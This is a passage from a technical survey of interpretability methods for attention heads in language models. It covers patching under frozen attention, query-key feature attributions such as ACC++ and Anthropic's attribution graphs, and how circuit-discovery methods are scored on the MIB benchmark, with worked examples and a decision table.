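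The Jacobian lens, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2026, also uses one matrix for many prompts. It averages the ordinary Jacobian from a layer to the final layer, including the softmax term. jspace, an open replication, fitted these matrices on 1,000 prompts. Golden argues that the lens shows which concepts a model represents, whereas the detached Jacobian captures exactly how the model computes a representation for a particular input. The detached Jacobian does this only for the part of the computation that remains once the attention weights, gates and normalization factors are given. It doesn't explain how the model computes those values.

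### How much of a patching effect survives frozen attention

This omission matters more if changes often act by redirecting attention. In the experiment by Tanyel and Ayvaz described earlier, patches of whole residual-stream states in six small models kept 90% of their summed effect when the attention weights of every later head were fixed at their values from the unpatched run.

Each patch copied the state at one position from a run on a second sentence into a run on the first. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the effect as the change in the log odds of the two expected answers. The sentence pairs came from 78 tasks, including grammatical agreement, sentiment, facts about cities and indirect object identification. For each combination of model and task, they divided the sentence into regions and patched the last token of each region at every second layer. After they left out combinations with too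 few test sentences or no clear effect, 460 maps remained.

The figure of 0.90 does not validate the detached Jacobian as a whole, because the MLP gates and normalization factors could still change in response to the patch. The detached Jacobian freezes those too, and the experiment did not measure how much freezing them reduces accuracy.

A sum can also hide large failures. If one patch has an effect of 0.9 that does not depend on later attention and another has an effect of 0.1 that depends on it entirely, freezing attention preserves 0.90 of the total but misses the second effect completely. The maps also include the last word in late layers, which probably raises the total because a change there can reach the output along the residual stream with few attention layers left to freeze. The sentences in each pair also tend to share a template, so their attention patterns may differ less than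 those of unrelated prompts.

Freezing attention preserved a smaller share of the effect for other interventions at the same places. When Tanyel and Ayvaz copied only a learned direction of the state, trained to produce the second sentence's answer, freezing attention preserved 0.61 of the summed effect. This share varied widely from place to place. In the earlier film-review example, most of the learned direction's effect at the verb depended on attention, but freezing attention removed only 3% of its effect at the adjective in layer 2. Freezing also removed more of the effect on tasks about words such as "ever", which need a negative word like "no" earlier in the sentence, than on agreement tasks.

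All the models were base models. Tanyel and Ayvaz also mapped four models with seven to nine billion parameters, but only on three grammatical tasks, and the 0.90 does not include them. An analyst who wants to use a fixed-attention map on a larger model can repeat the measurement on that model for a sample of patches, which takes one extra forward pass per patch.

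## Tracing an attention score to its query and key features

Holding attention fixed gives no credit to the queries and keys that determined where a head attends. An analyst can recover this credit by splitting the attention score into contributions from features at the query and key positions. The score is computed before the softmax, so the split doesn't require differentiating the softmax, and saturation cannot shrink the contributions. But a score affects attention only through its difference from the other scores, so the analyst also has to choose what to compare it with.

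### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Let $x$ be the residual stream at the query's position and $x_j$ the stream at position $j$. With $M = W_Q^\top W_K/\sqrt{d_k}$, the attention score is

$$a_j = x^\top M x_j.$$

This expression is bilinear, which means that it is linear in each stream vector while the other stays fixed. Now write both vectors as sums of features, $x = \sum_m \alpha_m f_m + e$ and $x_j = \sum_n \beta_{jn} h_n + e_j$. The numbers $\alpha_m$ and $\beta_{jn}$ are the features' activations, and the remainders $e$ and $e_j$ contain bias terms and anything the features leave unexplained. Multiplying out gives

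$$a_j = \sum_{m,n} \alpha_m \beta_{jn}\, f_m^\top M h_n + \sum_m \alpha_m f_m^\top M e_j + \sum_n \beta_{jn}\, e^\top M h_n + e^\top M e_j.$$

The terms add up to the score exactly, whichever features the analyst uses. The outputs of earlier heads and MLP layers can replace the features. If a normalization layer comes before the head, the analyst fixes its scaling factor at the value from that run. Many newer models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions, so $M$ depends on the distance between the two tokens.

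Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and a friend, and a head at a later "Aunt" attends to "Sally". The query has the features "an aunt's name comes next" with activation 2 and "a name comes next" with activation 1. The key at "Sally" has the features "name of an aunt" and "any name", each with activation 2. The table shows one possible set of terms.

| Query side | "Name of an aunt" | "Any name" | Remainder of the key |
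|---|---|---|---|
| "An aunt's name comes next" | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| "A name comes next" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Remainder of the query | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The score of "Sally" is 16. The friend's name has only the "any name" feature, so its score is 12, and an ordinary word with neither feature has a score of 10. If these are the only three positions, their attention weights are 0.980, 0.018 and 0.002.

### Choosing a position for comparison

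The largest term in the score of 16 is the 10 from the two remainders. All three positions receive it, so it has no effect on the attention weights. What matters is the difference between scores, because

$$\log\frac{s_1}{s_j} = a_1 - a_j = x^\top M (x_1 - x_j).$$

This difference splits into contributions from pairs of features, just as a score does. "Sally" scores 4 higher than the friend's name, all from the aunt features, which explains why the head attended more to this name than to the other. "Sally" scores 6 higher than the ordinary word, and 2 of that comes from "any name". This second comparison explains why the head attended more to a name than to an ordinary word.

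The largest competing score is a sensible default because it has the most influence on the log-odds of the first weight. In the example, the log-odds are 3.87, close to the score difference of 4 from the friend's name.

Saturation still complicates the interpretation, because score differences can grow without limit while the weight cannot exceed one. Suppose two pairs of features each add 6 to the first of three scores, and the other two scores are 0. The first weight is 0.99999. It is still 0.995 without one of the pairs, but falls to one third without both. The split correctly assigns 6 to each pair but doesn't show that either pair alone would keep the weight close to one. The analyst has to remove the pairs and recompute the softmax to find that out.

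### Anthropic's query-key attributions

Researchers at Anthropic use attribution graphs to trace how a language model produces a particular output. The nodes are features, and the edges estimate how much one feature contributes to another in a later layer. The first graphs held the attention weights fixed to make these contributions linear. These graphs could show that information had moved from one token to another, but not which heads had moved it or why those heads attended there. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) extended the graphs to show both.

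One method for explaining where a head attends uses sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The method expands the residual stream at the query and key positions into these features, a bias and an error term, then lists the resulting query-key pairs by the size of their contribution to the attention score.

To credit the heads, they calculate a "head loading" for each edge. Take a source feature at position $j$ with activation $\alpha$ and direction $v$, and a target feature at position $i$ in the next layer with activation $\beta$ and direction $w$. The loading of head $h$ is

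$$\alpha\,\beta\, s^{h}_{ij}\; w^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, v,$$

where $s^h_{ij}$ is the head's recorded attention weight. To avoid tracking the many chains of heads between distant layers, Kamath and colleagues use features at every layer, so that no edge runs through more than one head in sequence. The drawback is that edges through MLP layers now depend on gradients and may hold only for the particular prompt.

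The loadings treat attention weights as constants, so saturation doesn't shrink the loadings either. An analyst uses them to find the important heads and then looks up those heads' feature pairs. The method doesn't combine the loadings and the feature pairs into an estimate of how much a query feature changes the output.

One case study uses the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The older graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, but that edge did not explain why the model attended to that token. The feature pairs show that the responsible heads respond both to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles. Kamath and colleagues then removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the keys of the most important heads, leaving the values unchanged, and the model predicted generic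 aunt names instead of "Sally".

This required changing roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When the researchers froze the attention of all the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that later heads, when not frozen, compensate by attending to the name themselves.

In another case, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The features on "banana" that contribute to the answer are broadly similar in both prompts, but different heads carry them. The pair of "yellow" and "banana" features raises the attention score in what the paper calls concordance heads and lowers it in discordance heads, while the pair of "red" and "banana" features has the opposite effect in each.

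To test this explanation, Kamath and colleagues strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in these heads' queries. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended to it more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". This is good evidence for splitting attention scores, because the features the heads moved did not explain the difference between the two answers.

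The attributions cover every position, including negative terms, so an analyst can compare positions by hand. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to find the competitors that matter. The attributions are also only parts of the score, so they don't show whether a head would remain saturated without a given pair.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes an interactive tool that uses the same attributions. In one text about Zambia, a head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. The feature pair with the largest attribution was an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambia feature in the key. An earlier head had copied the Zambia feature to "a" from the name of a Zambian nonprofit.

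To test this, Luger and colleagues changed only the country in the text. With "Zambia" in place of "Ivory Coast", the weight fell to 0.08, which supports their view that the head attends to a country that doesn't fit. Across the other 51 African countries, however, the median weight was only 0.27, so a mismatch alone doesn't explain the original 0.87.

Feature pairs from individual prompts can also suggest too broad a rule. Another head connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776, and its feature pairs seemed to cover all years from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried each year, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. They add that studying one query and one key at a time would miss any rule that depends on competition between tokens, such as attending to one kind of token only when another is absent.

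### Attention-causal communication

Sparse autoencoders need training, and their features may miss part of the residual stream. Gabriel Franco and Mark Crovella instead take directions from the head's own weights. The singular value decomposition $M = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$ splits the score into at most $d_k$ terms,

$$a_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (u_k \cdot x)(v_k \cdot x_j),$$

each of which pairs one query direction with one key direction.

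*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) used this approach to study indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where each head has 64 such terms. It discarded the largest set of terms that summed to zero or less, which typically left 20 or fewer terms and often just two or three. This early version worked on the raw score without a comparison position, so a term shared by all positions could appear to be an important signal. It also left out heads attending to the first token.

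Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, turned this into a causal question, known as attention-causal communication (ACC). When a head attends to a position, they look for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, such that the head would not have attended there if those components had not written to that subspace. They call the components' contributions to that subspace signals.

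To answer this without the nonlinear softmax, they use a linear stand-in. Their poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?* (Franco and Crovella), defines it as "relative attention", the score minus the average of the other scores. For position 1 of $n$, it is

$$c_1 = a_1 - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq 1} a_j.$$

The comparison is with the average of the other positions, so any term shared by all positions cancels. Because $c_1$ is linear in the scores, it splits exactly into contributions from singular directions and earlier components.

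If the attention weight is above $1/n$, the relative attention $c_1$ is positive. This is because $e^{a_1}$ is then greater than the average of all the exponentials, which is at least the exponential of the average score, so $a_1$ must be above average. Removing signals until $c_1$ reaches zero therefore guarantees that the weight is at most $1/n$.

The reverse does not hold. With scores of 5, 6 and 0, the first position has a relative attention of 2 but a weight of only 0.27. In a long context, a second high score may also barely change the average. With one score of 16, one of 15.9 and 998 of 0, the top position's relative attention is almost 16, but its weight is only 0.52. Relative attention also keeps rising with the score after the weight has levelled off, so it doesn't account for saturation.

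Franco and Crovella found that the subspaces were consistently small. Intervening on the signals changed the models' performance but hardly changed the direction of the residual vectors. Their method uses a single forward pass and no noise prompt, and the resulting circuits performed comparably to those from other methods. They also found signals that make heads attend to attention sinks.

### ACC++: returning to the true attention weight

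In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) replaced relative attention with the actual attention weight. Their refined method, ACC++, searches for signals in the query and in the keys separately.

1. Treat what each earlier component writes along each singular direction as a candidate signal, and compute its contribution $c_{ij}$ to the score of every position $j$.
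2. Credit each candidate using integrated gradients, along a path from equal scores to the actual ones.
3. Remove the candidates in order of credit and recompute the softmax each time, until the attention weight falls below $k/n$, with $k$ between 1.5 and 2.5.

With $p(t) = \mathrm{softmax}(t a)$, the credit for candidate $i$ at position 1 is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 p_1(t)\Big(c_{i1} - \sum_j c_{ij}\, p_j(t)\Big)\, dt.$$

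ACC++ differentiates the softmax, but its path starts at equal attention, where the derivative is large. The bracket compares the candidate's contribution at position 1 with its weighted average contribution, so a candidate that contributes equally to all positions gets zero credit. The credits add up to $s_1 - 1/n$.

The next table gives these measures for the Aunt Sally example, where each row of the earlier table counts as one candidate signal in the query.

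| Query signal | Contribution to the three scores | Relative attention | ACC++ credit | Fall in weight if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "An aunt's name comes next" | 4, 0, 0 | 4 | 0.550 | 0.511 |
| "A name comes next" | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.048 | 0.004 |
| Remainder of the query | 11, 11, 10 | 0.5 | 0.048 | 0.004 |

The remainder supplies 11 of the 16 points of raw score, but removing it hardly changes the weight. ACC selects signals until they account for the total relative attention of 5, so here it selects all three. ACC++ selects only the first, because removing that signal lowers the weight to 0.47, below the threshold for any $k$ in the range. The ordinary gradient would have estimated that removing it lowers the weight by only 0.08.

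ACC++ also handles the earlier example in which two pairs of features each add 6 to the first score. If each pair comes from a separate signal, both signals get a credit of one third. After the first is removed, the weight is still 0.995, which is above the threshold of 0.83 for $k = 2.5$, so the procedure removes the second too. Because it calculates the credits only once, it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest set of signals.

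Franco and colleagues repeated the ACC experiments on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The most common signals used one singular direction. The circuits had fewer nodes and edges than before but matched the reference circuits about as well. Removing or boosting the signals changed performance on indirect object identification more than doing the same to random signals.

Franco and colleagues also traced a circuit for each correctly answered prompt in a set of 3,000 indirect object prompts. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two families, depending on whether the correct answer was the first or second name. The same name mover head received very different signals in the two families. When the answer was the second name, such as "Kelly" in "Jack and Kelly", four earlier heads marked it with a feature automatically labeled as the second item in a parallel pair. When the answer was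 the first name, the head relied on more general cues about sentence structure. The researchers regard these labels as suggestive because a language model both wrote and judged them.

The choice of $k$ is a rule of thumb, and lower values give larger circuits. ACC++ doesn't trace what causes an MLP layer to write a signal. It also selects signals by their effect on the attention weight, not on the output, so it can include signals that only move attention between positions with similar value vectors.

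### Defining a feature by contrast

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, use the comparison to find the features themselves. For each query $q$, they choose a key $k^+$ that matches it on some feature and a key $k^-$ that doesn't, keeping everything else as similar as possible. They then calculate

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^{+\top}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^{-\top}\big].$$

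The parts shared by the two kinds of key cancel in $\Delta C$, and its leading singular vectors give the feature's directions in the query and the key. Projecting a query onto these directions splits the score at every position into a part for each feature and a remainder.

Lee and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with prompts that list nine objects in labelled boxes and ask where one of them is. Heads that attend to the right box use both the object's place in the list, which takes up two or three dimensions, and its identity, which takes up nine or ten. Swapping one of these components between the keys of the right box and another box moved some of the attention to the other box. Swapping both moved most of it, while swapping random components of the same size had a negligible effect. These tests measure the actual attention after the swap, so they include any effect of saturation.

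The analyst has to know in advance which features to look for. If two features share directions, the result also depends on which one the analyst projects out first. The split applies to raw scores, so part of the remainder may be the same at every position and have no effect on the attention weights.

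## Comparing the methods and choosing one

Researchers have compared these methods mainly in two ways. Some build a circuit from a method's highest-scoring components and test whether it still does the task. Others compare the method's estimate for each component with the measured effect of patching it. The results conflict. GIM, which flattens the softmax in the backward pass, does very well in the first kind of test and badly in the second.

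### Scoring whole circuits

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark in *MIB* (2025) to check whether new interpretability methods are real improvements. Its circuit track scores whole circuits in four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, on indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions.

The evaluator keeps a method's top-scoring edges and gives all the other edges their activations from a noise prompt. It then measures $m$, the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. If $C$ is the circuit, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every edge replaced, the circuit's faithfulness is

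$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer as strongly as the full model does. The score can be higher than 1 because a circuit can leave out components that favour the wrong answer.

The benchmark combines the results for different circuit sizes into two scores. With $C_k$ for the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges, they are

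$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when the circuits favour the right answer more strongly. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is 0 if every circuit matches the full model. Both are integrals over circuit size, which the evaluator approximates from ten sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges.

No single set of circuits can do well on both scores. If every circuit matched the model, CMD would be 0 and CPR only 1. CMD is at least the difference between CPR and 1, so circuits with a CPR of 2 are, on average, at least as far from the model's behaviour as an empty circuit.

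A method can still do well on both because the evaluator builds separate circuits for each metric. For CPR it ranks edges by their signed scores, so edges that hurt the right answer come last. For CMD it ranks them by absolute value. Edin and colleagues object that CMD penalizes a method for correctly finding strong negative edges, since these enter the circuit early and lower its faithfulness. The objection is fair if the aim is to find the components that help with a task, but explaining what the model does requires the negative components too.

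### How the gradient methods score

The next table gives the averages that Edin and colleagues report over eleven combinations of model and task. EAP is edge attribution patching, and EAP-IG averages its gradients along a path between the two inputs.

| Method | Average CPR (higher is better) | Average CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| EAP | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG | 1.56 | 0.07 |
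| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

GIM had a higher CPR than EAP and EAP-IG in all eleven combinations but only tied with EAP-IG on CMD. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM may be better at distinguishing positive edges from negative ones, which helps only with CPR.

Combining methods can also work well. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of doing this in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, such as averaging the scores that different methods give to an edge. A hybrid of EAP-IG and a learned mask came close to GIM's CPR on indirect object identification in two models. On multiple-choice questions in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the hybrid's CPR was only half of GIM's (1.22 against 2.47), but its CMD was better (0.04 against 0.10).

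### Why GIM wins one comparison and loses the other

Zhang and Wang scored estimates for single attention heads by the top-5 relative error described earlier, which covers the five heads with the largest true effects. GIM was significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tests. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, its error was 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for attribution patching. GIM had the lower error only when GPT-2 small had to predict a later year (41.4%, compared with 44.1%).

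GIM's halved gradients may explain some of this error, but shrinking every estimate by the same factor would not change the ranking of the heads, and GIM's rankings were also worse. In the GPT-2 test on indirect objects, GIM's top five heads included an average of 75% of the true top five, compared with 88% for attribution patching.

The results probably conflict mainly because the two tests measure different things. When two keys can replace each other, GIM overstates the effect of each one alone. The overstatement counts as an error in a per-component test, but it helps keep the keys in the circuit.

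Exact patching of single edges gives some evidence for this explanation. It has no per-component error by definition, so it should have the best CPR if the two tests measured the same thing. The table compares its CPR with that of other methods. The second-order scores come from Zhang and Wang, and the others come from Edin and colleagues.

| Model and task | EAP | EAP-IG | Five second-order steps | GIM | Exact edge patching |
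|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 1.20 | 1.85 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, indirect object | 0.26 | 1.63 | 1.76 | 2.02 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.33 | 2.47 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2 2B, indirect object | 1.29 | 3.20 | 2.15 | 3.54 | – |
| Gemma-2 2B, multiple choice | 1.49 | 1.64 | 1.97 | 2.52 | – |
| Gemma-2 2B, easy science | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.94 | 2.36 | – |

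Exact patching has the highest CPR in GPT-2 small but is far behind GIM in Qwen. The second-order steps also do better than exact patching in Qwen, which is a little puzzling because they approximate the same single-edge effects that exact patching measures. Some other difference between the experiments may have contributed.

Accurate estimates of single effects help with circuits, but not as much as GIM's allowance for joint effects. In Zhang and Wang's own comparison, the second-order steps beat EAP and EAP-IG on both CPR and CMD in five of the six settings.

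The per-head result also depends on the error measure. In a smaller comparison on Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang took the median error over all heads instead of the error on the top five, and GIM had a lower error than attribution patching (2.6% against 4.4%). They say they followed GIM's public code but describe only its change to the softmax, so it is unclear whether their version included the other two changes.

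### Matryoshka Attribution

The first results in *MIB* favoured attribution methods and methods that learn which components to keep. Matryoshka Attribution, which Arora and colleagues published in September 2026, belongs to the second group. It learns one score $S_i$ for each component by repeating four steps.

1. Draw a pair of prompts and a random number $k$ of components to keep.
2. Give each component a mask value $\alpha_i = \sigma(S_i + c_k)$, with the constant $c_k$ chosen so that the mask values add up to $k$.
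3. Run the model with each component's output set to $\alpha_i$ times its own activation plus $1 - \alpha_i$ times its activation from the noise prompt.
4. Backpropagate from the logit difference and adjust the scores to increase it.

Because $k$ changes from step to step, the same scores have to work for every circuit size.

The method averaged a CPR of 5.6 on the benchmark's hidden test set, while the runner-up scored 1.95. The method ranked first on the public leaderboard as of September 2026. GIM's 2.13 comes from the public test set, so it is not directly comparable with these two scores.

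Arora and colleagues themselves criticize CPR, first because the logit difference has no upper limit, so very high faithfulness at some circuit sizes can make up for poor faithfulness at others. By the inequality above, circuits with an average CPR of 5.6 must have an average CMD of at least about 4.6. These circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does, so they describe its normal behaviour poorly.

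Their second objection is that large circuits dominate the score. Circuits with at most 5% of the edges account for about 5% of the area under the curve, while those with more than 20% account for 80%. Even a random ordering of the edges scores about 0.25, because faithfulness rises from roughly 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half of the model to all of it.

They propose a different score, compactness, which measures how often the circuit ranks the right answer above the wrong one and averages this over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. On the benchmark's ten sizes, circuits with at most 5% of the edges account for 57% of the score. Matryoshka Attribution's lead is much less clear on compactness. It is ahead of integrated gradients for some kinds of component and slightly behind for others. Training it mostly on small circuits puts it ahead but lowers its CPR somewhat.

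The training objective is nearly the same as CPR, since both average the logit difference evenly over circuit sizes. So the 5.6 shows that optimizing for a circuit score works much better than estimating single effects and ranking them, but not that the learned scores accurately estimate anything. Adding the same number to every score leaves all the masks unchanged, so only their order is meaningful.

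Learning from interventions has the advantage of testing each component while many others are partly or fully replaced, so it can show that a key matters once its substitute is gone. Partial replacement can also move a saturated head's scores to a range where the softmax is steep. The method still uses the ordinary softmax derivative, so it depends on training reaching that range often enough.

It also takes little computation. Arora and colleagues ran one backward pass per training example, using 500 examples to rank heads and MLP blocks and 5,000 to rank edges. Attribution patching takes about as many passes over the same number of prompt pairs.

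### What the benchmarks leave out

None of these evaluations isolates saturated heads. The benchmark includes edges into queries and keys, but its scores combine them with all the other edges. Zhang and Wang patched head outputs, not queries or keys. The AtP* experiments come closest because they ranked queries and keys separately.

Many differences between methods may have little to do with attention. When Arora and colleagues compared rankings of heads and MLP blocks, the weaker gradient methods ranked the heads largely as Matryoshka Attribution did but ranked the MLP blocks differently. Li and Subramani found that MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits that EAP-IG selected in two Gemma-2 models.

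Edin and colleagues also included the query-key correction from AtP* in their layer-by-layer comparison, and GIM did significantly better than the correction in early layers. But they tested whole residual-stream states, while the correction targets queries and keys. A more direct test would be to select heads that put, say, 95% of their attention on one position, patch their queries and keys, and compare each method's estimates with the measured effects.

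A faithful circuit may also not be specific to its task. Li and Subramani removed circuits of heads and MLP blocks from five models. For circuits found with EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific but varied more between examples.

### A decision table

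The choice of method should depend first on the question being asked. The table gives the compute each method needs for one prompt pair, measured in forward passes, with a backward pass counted as two.

| Question | Variable | Method | Cost | Known failure | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which queries redirect a head? | Query | Query-key correction | Under 6 for all queries and keys | Treats later layers as linear | Patch the top queries |
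| Which keys attract a head's attention? | Key | Query-key correction | Under 6 for all queries and keys | Misses keys that can replace each other | Patch similar keys together |
| Which positions supply the information a head moves? | Value | Attribution patching | 4 for all values | Ignores why the head attended there | Patch the top values |
| Which heads affect the output? | Head output | Attribution patching, or direct patching if there are few heads | 4 for all heads, or 1 per patch | Misses effects through later saturated heads | Patch in both directions |
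| Which connections form a circuit? | Edge | EAP-IG with five steps, or GIM | About 16, or 4 | Scores are not effect sizes | Test the circuit on new prompts |
| Which components preserve a behaviour over a whole dataset? | Head output or edge | Matryoshka Attribution | About 4 per training example | Circuits can exaggerate the behaviour | Compare the logit difference with the full model's |
| Why did a head prefer one position to another? | Features in the query and key | Split the difference between the two scores | 1, plus the cost of finding features | Does not show whether the head stays saturated | Remove a feature and recompute the softmax |

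Zhang and Wang recommend second-order corrections for attention heads in their guide. The table doesn't include them because patching a head directly gives the exact answer and was faster in the timings described earlier.

### Which keys steer a name-copying head?

Suppose a model reads "Mary came in. Mary looked tired, so John gave a drink to" and predicts "Mary". One head attends from the last word to the names and copies whatever it attends to. An analyst wants to know which keys make the head attend to the names. In the noise prompt, "Someone" replaces the first "Mary" and "She" replaces the second, so all the positions still match those in the original prompt.

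The analyst first looks at the attention pattern. Suppose the head's scores are 7 for the first "Mary", 4 for the second and 1 for "John", and the weights elsewhere are negligible. The weights on these three tokens are then 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002. The head is close to saturated, so the plain gradient is suspect. Since the question is also about keys, the query-key correction fits this case, according to the table.

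Let the output be the head's contribution to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", with values of 1, 1 and −1 at the three names. Patching either "Mary" key lowers that key's score to 1.

| Patched key | Plain gradient | Query-key correction | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First "Mary" | −0.027 | −0.086 | −0.086 |
| Second "Mary" | −0.0007 | −0.0002 | −0.0002 |
| Both (sum of the two estimates) | −0.028 | −0.086 | −0.662 |

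The correction is exact for each key, because here the output depends only on this head's attention. Patched separately, the first key has a modest effect and the second has none. Because the two positions have similar values, the check given in the table is to patch both keys together. This lowers the output by 0.662, nearly eight times the sum of the separate effects. The separate effects miss the second key's role as a backup, which compensates when only the first key is patched.

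In a real model, the analyst would run all three patches and measure the final logits. If heads share keys, the analyst should change the keys for this head only. The analyst can then split the score difference between each "Mary" and "John" into query and key features to find out why these keys attract attention.
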